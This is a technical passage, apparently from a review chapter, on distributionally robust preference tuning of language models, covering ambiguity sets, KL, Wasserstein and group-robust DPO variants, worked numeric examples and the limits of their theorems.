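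If a batch of four preference pairs has DPO losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5, the model gives the annotators' choices probabilities of 82%, 67%, 55% and 22%. Ordinary training weights the pairs equally, for an average loss of 0.675. How the ambiguity set measures distance determines whether an adversary can raise this average by changing the weights or by changing the pairs themselves.

### Choosing a distance and a radius

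The ambiguity set usually contains every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q, P) \le \rho\}.$$

A radius of zero gives ordinary training. A larger radius covers more shifts but may make the model do worse on the original data.

The company in the earlier example collects 90% of its preference pairs from software developers and 10% from teachers, but then serves equal numbers of each. If nothing else changes, the new distribution is at most 0.4 from the old one in total variation and at most 0.51 in KL divergence. A set large enough to include this shift also includes many irrelevant ones, such as a rise in the share of mislabelled pairs from 10% to 50%. The adversary picks whichever shift gives the highest loss, even if it would never happen in use.

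A single distance between whole distributions also doesn't distinguish changes in group shares, prompts and labels. Jian and Yang note that earlier robust versions of DPO do not model these three levels jointly. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the shifts a method covers depend on both the kind of ambiguity set and its radius.

Statistics offers one way to choose the radius. An earlier review, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), gives a formula for a radius that makes the ambiguity set an approximate confidence region for the true distribution. For $N$ examples in $m$ categories, the 95% radius in KL divergence is

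$$\rho = \frac{\chi^2_{m-1,\,0.95}}{2N},$$

where the numerator is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With 1,000 preference pairs in four equally common categories, the radius is 0.0039. This is enough for one category's share to rise from 25% to about 29%, but far too small for the company's change of users.

The formula protects against sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, but collecting more pairs from developers doesn't bring their preferences closer to teachers' preferences. The training data therefore can't determine the right radius for a shift in users, and Xu and colleagues leave the strength of their robust objectives as a setting to tune.

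### Total variation moves weight to the hardest pairs

Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use it to prepare models for changes in prompts. Their algorithm draws a batch of $n$ pairs and finds the weights $q_i$ that solve

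$$\max_q \sum_{i=1}^n q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big|q_i - \frac{1}{n}\Big| \le \rho.$$

Moving a weight of $\delta$ from pair $i$ to pair $j$ raises the average loss by $\delta(\ell_j - \ell_i)$. The adversary therefore takes weight from the pair with the lowest loss and gives it to the pair with the highest. In the example, a radius of 0.25 lets it move all the weight of the first pair to the fourth. The weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the average loss rises to

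$$0.675 + 0.25 \times (1.5 - 0.2) = 1.0.$$

The algorithm then updates the model using the new weights. At a radius of 0.5, the second pair also loses its weight, and the average is 1.275. At 0.75, all the weight is on the fourth pair and the average is 1.5, the highest possible. In a batch of $n$ pairs, this happens once the radius reaches $1 - 1/n$, so a radius of 1 lets all the weight fall on one example whatever the batch size. Training would then learn from only one of the 64 pairs in a typical batch, and that pair might be mislabelled. Mandal and colleagues' reward models became much less accurate once the radius reached 0.4.

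The same weighting works for reward models and DPO, and only the loss changes. In reinforcement learning, the adversary reweights prompts instead of preference pairs, moving weight to those where the policy's response has the lowest reward after the KL penalty. Mandal and colleagues analyse this step for natural policy gradient, which scales each update by its effect on the policy's output probabilities. In their experiments, they use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a more common algorithm, and apply the weights to its reward signal.

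The adversary can also operate within individual responses. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) defines ambiguity sets over spans of tokens, so that training can emphasise the spans where the policy does worst.

### KL divergence gives exponential weights

Xu and colleagues' KLDPO uses a KL ambiguity set with the DPO loss. The divergence of the weights $q_i$ from equal weights is $\sum_i q_i \log(nq_i)$. To find the worst weights within a given radius, one can subtract this divergence from the weighted loss, multiplied by a positive number $\tau$:

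$$\max_q \; \sum_i q_i \ell_i - \tau \sum_i q_i \log(nq_i), \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of weight between any two pairs must leave the expression unchanged. Its derivative, $\ell_i - \tau(\log(nq_i) + 1)$, must therefore be the same for every pair. Solving for the weight gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is called the temperature. A lower temperature concentrates the weight more strongly and corresponds to a larger radius. With $\tau = 0.5$, the exponentials for the four losses are 1.49, 2.23, 3.32 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 27.12, gives the weights in the last column:

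| Loss | Ordinary training | Total variation, radius 0.25 | KL, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.122 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.741 |
| Weighted average | 0.675 | 1.0 | 1.23 |

Unlike total variation, KL divergence gives each pair a weight that rises smoothly with its loss and never reaches zero. Both weightings add to DPO's existing emphasis on pairs the policy gets wrong. If all four margins respond equally to parameter changes, the hardest pair accounts for 45% of the total update under ordinary DPO, 67% under total variation and 86% under KL divergence.

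KLDPO fixes the temperature instead of the radius, which avoids solving for the temperature in every batch. As a result, the radius changes during training. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a radius of 0.54. If training halves all four losses, the same temperature corresponds to a radius of 0.15. The ambiguity set therefore tends to shrink as the policy fits its training data.

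KLDPO uses the average loss over a batch to compute its weights. Large training runs split each batch across many processors, and the few pairs on each one give a noisy estimate of that average, so Xu and colleagues gather the losses from all processors.

### Wasserstein distance changes the pairs themselves

Wasserstein distance is based on how far the examples in one distribution must move to turn it into another. A Wasserstein ambiguity set can therefore include distributions with preference pairs that are not in the dataset. Xu and colleagues use such a set in WDPO.

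Suppose the adversary moves each pair $z_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, and that the root mean square of these moves may not exceed $\rho$. Let $g_i = \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta)\|$ be the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pair. A small move raises that pair's loss by at most about $g_i\|\delta_i\|$, so the adversary solves

$$\max_\delta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i \|\delta_i\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2 \le \rho^2.$$

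By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best strategy is to move each pair in proportion to its gradient. The worst-case loss is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i + \rho \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

The adversary has disappeared, leaving the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its gradient.

The gradient depends on how the model represents text, so the four losses alone don't determine the penalty. Suppose for illustration that moving a pair by one unit changes its margin by one. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin has size $1 - e^{-\ell}$, so the four gradients have sizes 0.18, 0.33, 0.45 and 0.78, with a root mean square of 0.49. With a radius of 0.5, the worst-case loss is about $0.675 + 0.5 \times 0.49 = 0.92$. The fourth pair's loss rises from 1.5 to about 2.1, whereas reweighting could never raise the average above 1.5.

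In a real model, the gradient is $1 - e^{-\ell}$ multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to changes in the pair. Training can reduce the penalty by making the margin less sensitive to small changes, as intended, but also by making margins larger.

Applying this to language models requires several compromises. Text consists of separate tokens, so WDPO can't take a gradient with respect to the text itself. It instead uses the gradient with respect to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but most points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text. The theory also allows the adversary to change the label, but the embedding penalty leaves the label fixed.

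Xu and colleagues justify the penalty for the case where the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows. For large training runs, they replaced the root mean square of the gradients with the mean of their squares, which is easier to compute on separate processors. They call the replacement an upper bound because $\sqrt{x} \le x$, which is true only when $x$ is at least 1. In the example, the mean square is 0.24, so the replacement roughly halves the penalty. Each WDPO update also requires two gradient computations, so it takes more computation than KLDPO.

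The distance between two texts' embeddings may be a poor measure of how differently people would judge them. Adding "not" changes one token but can reverse a piece of advice, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every token. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists this mismatch among the limits of robust DPO, and Mandal and colleagues suggest using distances designed for text.

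### DRO-REBEL replaces labels with reward differences

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply these ambiguity sets to REBEL, a reinforcement learning method based on regression. In each round of REBEL, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The new policy $\pi_\theta$ then minimises

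$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

REBEL's loss is the squared difference between a margin and the difference in rewards. The margin is like DPO's, but with the current policy as the reference model and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. If the margin is 0.4 and the reward difference is 1.0, the loss is 0.36. The loss falls to zero when the margin reaches 1.0 and rises again beyond that, so REBEL, unlike DPO, gives every pair's margin a finite target.

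DRO-REBEL replaces the DPO loss with this squared error and uses the same KL weights and Wasserstein penalty. If the four losses in the example were squared errors, the KL weights would be unchanged. DRO-REBEL also offers a chi-squared ambiguity set, which limits the average of $(nq_i - 1)^2$ to a radius $\rho$. If $\rho$ is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss is the mean plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. For the four losses and a radius of 0.25, this is $0.675 + 0.5 \times 0.497 = 0.92$.

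For larger radii, one can find the worst case by minimising over a single number $u$:

$$\min_u \left\{u + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\ell_i - u,\,0)^2}\right\}.$$

Sahu and Wells print $\sqrt{2\rho}$ where this standard formula has $\sqrt{1+\rho}$. Their version has no finite minimum for radii below 0.5, because the expression keeps falling as $u$ decreases.

DRO-REBEL doesn't depend on a fixed set of old responses, because the policy generates new ones in every round. But the reward model that scores them is usually trained on earlier preference data. If new users would judge the responses differently, neither the new responses nor the new weights correct the scores.

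### What the theorems guarantee

Xu and colleagues prove how closely WDPO and KLDPO approach the policy that each would find with unlimited data. They assume log-linear policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta^\top \psi(x,y')}}.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features, and training changes only their weights $\theta$. Training a language model also changes the features. Xu and colleagues believe their analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but their theorems cover only the log-linear case.

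The second assumption is coverage across the whole ambiguity set. Let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. There must be a positive number $\lambda$ such that, for every distribution $Q$ in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top\big] \succeq \lambda I.$$

The two responses must differ by some minimum amount in every feature and every weighted combination of them, whatever data the adversary chooses.

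This assumption is strong because a KL set of radius $\rho$ contains the training distribution restricted to any subset that makes up at least $e^{-\rho}$ of the data. For the radius of 0.54 in the example, that is 58%. If neither response mentions sustainability in 60% of pairs, the adversary can choose a distribution containing only those pairs. The responses then never differ in this feature, and the assumption fails. It also fails for any policy with more than one feature if the adversary can put all the weight on one pair. The theorems therefore apply only when the radius is small enough for the data to cover all the features under every allowed shift.

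Under these assumptions, the error in the estimated parameters is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$ for WDPO and KLDPO, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore requires 16 times as many pairs for the robust methods, but only four times as many for DPO. The difference comes from the proof, which for DPO bounds the error using the gradient of the average loss. The worst-case loss is harder to differentiate because the adversary's choice depends on the policy. Xu and colleagues instead show that the loss is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of its minimum, which limits the squared parameter error to the same order and the error itself to order $n^{-1/4}$. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the robust methods need more data.

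Mandal and colleagues instead analyze how much computation their algorithms need to bring the worst-case loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. For linear reward models, and for DPO with log-linear policies, they need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with batches of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ requires about 16 times as many samples in total. The batches must be large because the worst case within a small batch is a biased estimate of the worst case for the whole distribution.

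Their theorem for reinforcement learning needs far fewer updates, of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but batches of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. It also assumes that every weight stays above a fixed positive minimum. The total variation adversary usually violates this assumption, because it removes all the weight from the easiest examples once the radius reaches $1/n$.

Sahu and Wells identify a gap in the proofs for WDPO and KLDPO. The proofs bound the sampling error for one policy chosen in advance, then apply that bound to a policy chosen using the same data. This step requires one that holds for all candidate policies at once. Sahu and Wells supply such a bound for DRO-REBEL and first obtain the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate. With a more detailed analysis and further conditions, they improve the rate to $n^{-1/2}$ for the Wasserstein and KL versions, matching ordinary DPO. Their bound also shows explicitly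 that the error grows with the number of features.

The DPO loss flattens as margins grow, so Xu and colleagues' bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the permitted size of the parameters. DRO-REBEL avoids this factor because its squared loss has constant curvature, although its KL version has a different exponential constant. The faster rate for the chi-squared version is a conjecture. Sahu and Wells say in their introduction that the improvement also applies to WDPO and KLDPO, but they later make this conditional on showing that the DPO loss meets the necessary conditions.

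All of these results concern a model's performance on its own robust objective. They don't show that real users fall within the ambiguity set, or that a lower worst-case loss leads to better responses.

### Reweighting cannot add missing pairs

If a distribution includes examples that have zero probability under the training distribution, its KL divergence from the training distribution is infinite. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) explains that a KL ambiguity set therefore excludes such distributions, however large its radius. Total variation sets can in principle include them, and Kuhn and colleagues distinguish sets that allow new examples from restricted sets that don't. An algorithm that only reweights a batch always uses the restricted kind, so it can't add German prompts to a dataset that has none.

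The same limit applies to labels. Suppose the dataset's only pair about stress at work records a preference for a comforting response over a practical one. KLDPO can change the weight of that pair, but it can't represent users who prefer the practical response. The theoretical ambiguity set includes such users because the Bradley–Terry model gives both choices a positive probability, but the set used in training contains only the recorded label. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses this by letting the preference probability vary while keeping the prompt and responses fixed.

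Reweighting is better suited to an aggregated preference dataset that includes the relevant users but gives them too little weight. If teachers supply 10% of the pairs and the model predicts their choices badly, their pairs will tend to have high losses and gain weight, even if no one recorded who labelled them. But mislabelled pairs also tend to have high losses. If the fourth label in the example is a mistake, total variation doubles its influence on the average loss and KL divergence triples it. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many methods for handling outliers instead optimise for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, which reduces the influence of examples that fit badly.

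Even when the right pairs are present, reweighting may not change the final model much. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) compare reweighting with ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). They consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Each update adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly. Any set of example weights that brings the training loss to zero therefore leads to the same model.

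Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same parameters with ordinary training, with fixed weights that balance the two digits, and with a robust objective that focuses on the digit the model fits worst. They also proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. A penalty on the parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

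These theorems don't directly cover preference tuning, which usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before the loss reaches zero. That early in training, the weights still affect which pairs the policy learns first and how far it moves on each, so the benefit of reweighting may depend on when training stops as well as on the ambiguity set.

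## How do objectives guard against changed labels, groups or response sources?

A general ambiguity set can cover changes in prompts, responses, labels and group shares at once, including many that will never happen. Developers who know which part of the data is unreliable can guard against changes in that part alone, but they need extra information, such as the labelling error rate, each annotator's group or the origin of each response. They also have to decide whether an unusual label is a mistake to ignore or a preference that future users may share.

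### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, of having been randomly reversed. Their method, rDPO, changes the loss so that its average over these reversals equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the recorded label and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ the DPO loss. Because $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the rDPO loss simplifies to the ordinary loss minus a multiple of the margin:

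$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Suppose the policy gives the truly preferred response a margin of 1, and 10% of labels are reversed. The DPO loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the reversed one, so the average loss in ordinary DPO training is 0.41. The rDPO losses are 0.19 and 1.44, and their weighted average is 0.31, the same as the DPO loss with clean labels.

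An older method, conservative DPO, averages $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which gives $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$. The added term discourages large margins, while rDPO encourages them. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour the comforting reply, ordinary DPO fits a preference of 70%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, conservative DPO fits 66% and rDPO fits 75%, because reversing one label in ten would turn a true share of 75% into 70%.

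With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, rDPO would fit 100%, attributing all the disagreement to error. Setting the rate too high can erase a real minority preference. The theory assumes the rate is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Held-out labels from the same annotators don't show how much of the disagreement is error, because they contain the same mixture of errors and real disagreement.

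For log-linear policies and data with good coverage, the researchers prove that the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of pairs. An error rate of 10% makes this bound 1.25 times as large as clean labels would. A rate of 40% makes it five times as large, and offsetting that takes 25 times as many pairs.

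rDPO's correction relies on similar pairs with opposite labels cancelling each other out. On a single pair with one label, its loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no lower limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, rDPO adds a constant 0.125 to the weight DPO gives the pair in each update, so the weight never falls to zero, however large the margin becomes. A policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately may therefore become even more overconfident than under DPO.

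A single error rate also describes a merged dataset poorly, because some sources are more reliable than others. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a separate probability for each pair that its label was flipped. A pair with a probability of 50% has no effect on training. Above 50%, the update pushes the policy towards the opposite label while the policy's preference is weak, but shrinks towards zero if the policy strongly favours the recorded label.

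### Dr. DPO reduces the weight of high-loss pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid estimating an error rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, minimises

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right),$$

which gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. The setting $\beta'$ is separate from DPO's $\beta$, and its default value is 1. At that value, $e^{-\ell_i}$ is simply the probability that the policy's margin gives to the recorded label. Dr. DPO then maximises the average of these probabilities, while DPO maximises the average of their logarithms. One wrong label can lower the average probability by at most $1/n$, but it can raise DPO's average loss without limit.

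KLDPO's weights go the other way. Xu and colleagues make them proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, without the minus sign. For the four losses used earlier, the two methods give these weights:

| Loss | Ordinary DPO | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.5$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 0.5$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.055 | 0.456 | 0.362 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.082 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.122 | 0.205 | 0.243 |
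| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.741 | 0.034 | 0.099 |

An example in the Dr. DPO paper confirms that the objective gives less weight to pairs with higher loss. A correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.1 and a reversed pair has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the correct pair gets about twice the weight it would have in ordinary training, and the reversed pair gets almost none.

Dr. DPO's formula selects the distribution with the highest log-likelihood, and therefore the lowest loss, although Wu and colleagues call the reweighted data a worst case and present the method as distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn and colleagues associate this optimistic approach with handling outliers. The same mix-up affects Wu and colleagues' main theorem. The proof puts an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which does not stop the loss from being large, but they present the theorem as an upper bound on the loss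 under correct labels.

### DPO-PRO changes only the preference probability

DPO-PRO, the method from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer the first response. An adversary may change only this share, replacing $q$ with any $p$ for which

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The expected loss is a straight-line function of $p$, so the worst case is always at one end of the permitted range. If the policy favours the first response, the adversary lowers the share to $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, or to zero if that is negative. If the policy favours the second, the adversary raises the share by the same amount, up to one. Unless the share reaches zero or one, the result is the DPO loss for a share of $q$ plus a penalty on the size of the margin:

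$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

The penalty is strongest when people are evenly divided. With a radius of 0.1 and 90% agreement, the worst-case share is 81%, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.42. With 70% agreement, the best margin falls from 0.85 to 0.22. With 60% agreement, the adversary can turn the majority into a minority, so the best margin is zero. The calculation is one line of arithmetic per pair, so it adds almost no computation.

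DPO-PRO needs an estimate of $q$ for every pair. Developers can get one by averaging several annotators' votes, querying a language model repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If a pair has only one label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Developers can replace 1 with a slightly smaller number, but the penalty is then equally strong for clear and contested pairs.

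In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) guard only against changed preference labels, arguing that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about the judgements behind the labels. They tune a language model to write reward functions for a maternal health programme run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, which can phone only a limited number of women each week. An instruction such as "prioritize older individuals" is ambiguous, and a judge comparing two reward functions has to guess which women each would lead the programme to call.

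That argument assumes the extra prompts come from the population that will use the model. Adding pairs from software developers would not make the dataset represent teachers' prompts any better. DPO-PRO also offers no protection when training annotators agree unanimously but new users disagree, because it permits no change when $q$ is 1.

### The same labels can call for opposite corrections

Suppose a dataset holds 100 labels on the same two replies to the stressed worker, 90 for the practical reply and 10 for the comforting one. The 10 labels may be slips by people who would all choose the practical reply on reflection. Alternatively, they may come from teachers, all of whom want comfort and who will make up half of the model's users. The prompts, responses and labels are identical in the two cases. If training can adjust the margin freely, each objective fits the following preference for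 the practical reply:

| Objective | Setting | Fitted preference for the practical reply |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 100% |
| Dr. DPO | $\beta' = 1$ | 100% |
| Dr. DPO | $\beta' = 2$ | 99% |
| Ordinary DPO | – | 90% |
| DPO-PRO | $\rho = 0.1$ | 81% |
| KLDPO | $\tau = 1$ | 75% |
| KLDPO | $\tau = 0.5$ | 68% |

If the 10 labels are mistakes, the correct answer is 100%, which both rDPO and Dr. DPO reach. The correct answer is 50% if half the users will be teachers, and KLDPO comes closest to it. At $\tau = 0.5$, KLDPO's average loss on those users is 0.76, compared with 1.20 for ordinary DPO. An untuned policy would do slightly better than KLDPO, at 0.69.

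Correcting for noise assumes that the future labels that matter will be more consistent than the training labels, which justifies larger margins. Smaller margins are safer when guarding against shift, because future labels are then assumed to be harder to predict from the training data. No choice of $\beta'$ or $\tau$ suits both aims, and nothing in a dataset with both problems indicates which pairs are affected by noise and which by shift.

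Dr. DPO and KLDPO both weight all pairs equally at the start of training, when every margin is zero. Their weights diverge once the policy has learned the most common pattern and the exceptions have higher losses. In a merged dataset where one source prefers refusals and another penalises them, Dr. DPO tends to strengthen whichever preference appears in more pairs. KLDPO gives more weight to the less common preference, but also to mislabelled pairs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, warn that a few mislabelled pairs with very large losses can dominate training under a KL ambiguity set.

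Asking annotators to label the same pair again can separate mistakes from unusual tastes. An annotator who made a mistake will usually change their choice, while one with an unusual taste will repeat it. Developers could also have trusted annotators recheck a sample of the high-loss pairs before deciding whether to give such pairs more or less weight.

### Training for the worst-off group

A record of who supplied each label gives developers another option. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss. If $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the average DPO loss on group $g$, the objective is

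$$\min_\theta \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\theta), \qquad \alpha_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g \alpha_g = 1.$$

The ambiguity set in Group Robust Preference Optimization contains every possible mixture of the groups. For the company with 90% of its pairs from developers and 10% from teachers, the set includes an even split and a user base of only teachers. Unlike KLDPO, the method can't single out individual mislabelled pairs, because all pairs in a group share one weight.

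At each training step, the algorithm draws a pair, multiplies its group's weight by an exponential of the loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then updates the policy on that pair, using the new group weight. Both updates divide by the group's size because larger groups are drawn more often. Suppose developers and teachers start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.4 and 0.9, and each round multiplies a group's weight by $e^{0.5\,\mathcal{L}_g}$. Teachers then have 56% of the weight after one round and 92% after ten.

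Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to each prompt, which lets the policy learn a different preference for each group. Without this information, if developers and teachers want opposite replies to the same prompt, the best worst-case result is a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 for both groups. Adding it requires the people building the model to know which group a user belongs to.

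The theory covers only log-linear policies, a simple class. For these, the researchers prove that the game between the policy and the group weights has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. They acknowledge that training for worst-case performance can reduce average performance, and describe a compromise between the two.

### When the worst group is only the noisiest

A group can have the highest loss because its members disagree with one another. Suppose 90% of developers make the same choice on a typical pair, but only 60% of teachers do. Even perfect predictions leave average losses of 0.33 for developers and 0.67 for teachers. The worst-case loss can never fall below 0.67, so reducing developers' loss below that level does not improve it. An untuned policy has a loss of 0.69, so the policy could learn almost nothing about developers' preferences and still be close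 to optimal under the worst-case objective.

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, compare each group's loss with what a good model could achieve. Their groups are tasks, such as being helpful or harmless. They first train a specialist model for each task and record its loss $\mathcal{L}_g^*$. They then train one general model, giving priority to the tasks where it falls furthest behind the specialist:

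$$\min_\theta \max_g \big[\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_g^*\big].$$

If a general model's loss is 0.50 for developers and 0.69 for teachers, Group Robust Preference Optimization gives priority to teachers, whose loss is higher. AutoMixAlign compares these losses with those of ideal specialist models. If the gap is 0.17 for developers and 0.02 for teachers, it gives priority to developers. One version of AutoMixAlign changes each task's weight in the loss, and the other changes how often training draws pairs from each task.

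Comparing the general model's loss with that of a specialist trained on each group corrects for random noise but not for consistent errors. If one source's labels always follow a wrong rule, such as preferring longer answers, a specialist can easily learn that rule and reach a low loss. The general model then has to learn the same rule to match that loss. The method also requires a separate model for every group, and a specialist trained on few pairs may give an unreliable reference loss.

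### When no one has recorded the groups

Many merged datasets record the source of each pair but not the annotator. A developer can treat each source as a group, which protects against changes in the mix of sources but not against changes within one. Pairs can also be grouped by their text, as Jian and Yang do in an experiment with K-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's centre. These clusters tend to reflect topics and styles, so they may put pairs from people with opposite tastes in the same group.

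*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) infers groups from the preferences themselves. It includes a proof that RLHF with a single reward can't fully align a policy with diverse preferences, and proposes learning several rewards instead. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method uses expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating which group the data belong to and refitting each group's model. The policy then maximises the lowest of the groups' average rewards, less the usual KL penalty:

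$$\max_\pi \min_k \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Suppose developers give a score of 2 to a reply with only practical steps, 1 to a reply that mixes steps with some comfort, and 0 to a reply with only comfort, while teachers give them 0, 2 and 1. If developers make up 90% of the data, the practical reply has the highest average score. But its lowest group score is 0 and the mixed reply's is 1, so a policy that maximizes the lowest group score would choose the mixed reply if it could give only one. If it can vary its replies and has no KL penalty, it does best by giving the practical reply a third of the time and the mixed reply otherwise, for an average of 1.33 in each group.

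The result depends on comparing scores between groups, and preference pairs do not determine absolute scores. Adding 3 to all the teachers' scores leaves their preferences unchanged, but developers then have the lower score for every reply, so practical steps become the best choice. Whoever trains the model must therefore choose a common scale, and that choice can change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) describes the same objective as a weighted sum of rewards with the least favourable weights, which makes it just as sensitive to scale.

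Inferred groups also depend on how many labels each person has supplied. If every annotator supplied only one, a group with unusual preferences would be hard to tell from labelling mistakes. Repeated labels from the same person make the two easier to tell apart, which is one reason to keep annotator records when merging datasets.

### DoRA favours responses from the target source

Changing group weights doesn't help if the problem is which models or people wrote the responses. Zhu and colleagues study datasets where some responses come from a target distribution, ideally text that people prefer, and others come from language models. Their method, DoRA, estimates how closely each training example matches the target and uses the estimate to scale that example's loss.

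It trains a classifier for each source to estimate the probability $c$ that a response came from the target. The ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the source is then

$$w(y \mid x) = \gamma\,\frac{c(y \mid x)}{1 - c(y \mid x)},$$

where $\gamma$ adjusts for the sizes of the two sets. If they are equally large, a response with $c = 0.8$ is four times as likely under the target as under the source, and one with $c = 0.2$ is a quarter as likely. DoRA combines the ratios for the responses in a training example into a factor $h_i$ and minimises

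$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{h_i \ell_i/\lambda}\right).$$

This is a KL-based robust objective with scaled losses. A small term in the denominator keeps $h_i$ from becoming very large when a classifier is nearly certain.

For the four losses in the example, a KL objective with $\lambda = 1$ and no scaling gives the hardest pair 50% of the weight. If that pair has $h = 0.2$ and the others have $h = 1$, its weight falls to 23%, and the scaling also reduces its update to a fifth. DoRA can therefore down-weight a difficult pair that looks unlike the target and still emphasise difficult pairs that resemble it. This addresses part of the conflict between noise and shift, but only if resemblance to the target is a good sign that a label is worth learning.

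The classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments make it doubtful that their objective guards against changed preferences. They were trained with the preferred response in each original pair marked as coming from the target and the rejected one as not. A classifier trained this way learns the preferences in the training data, including any unwarranted ones for length or format. If annotators' preferences change, it will still favour the old ones. Zhu and colleagues also note that UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from many models, which violates their assumption of a single target source.

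### TPO combines three kinds of protection

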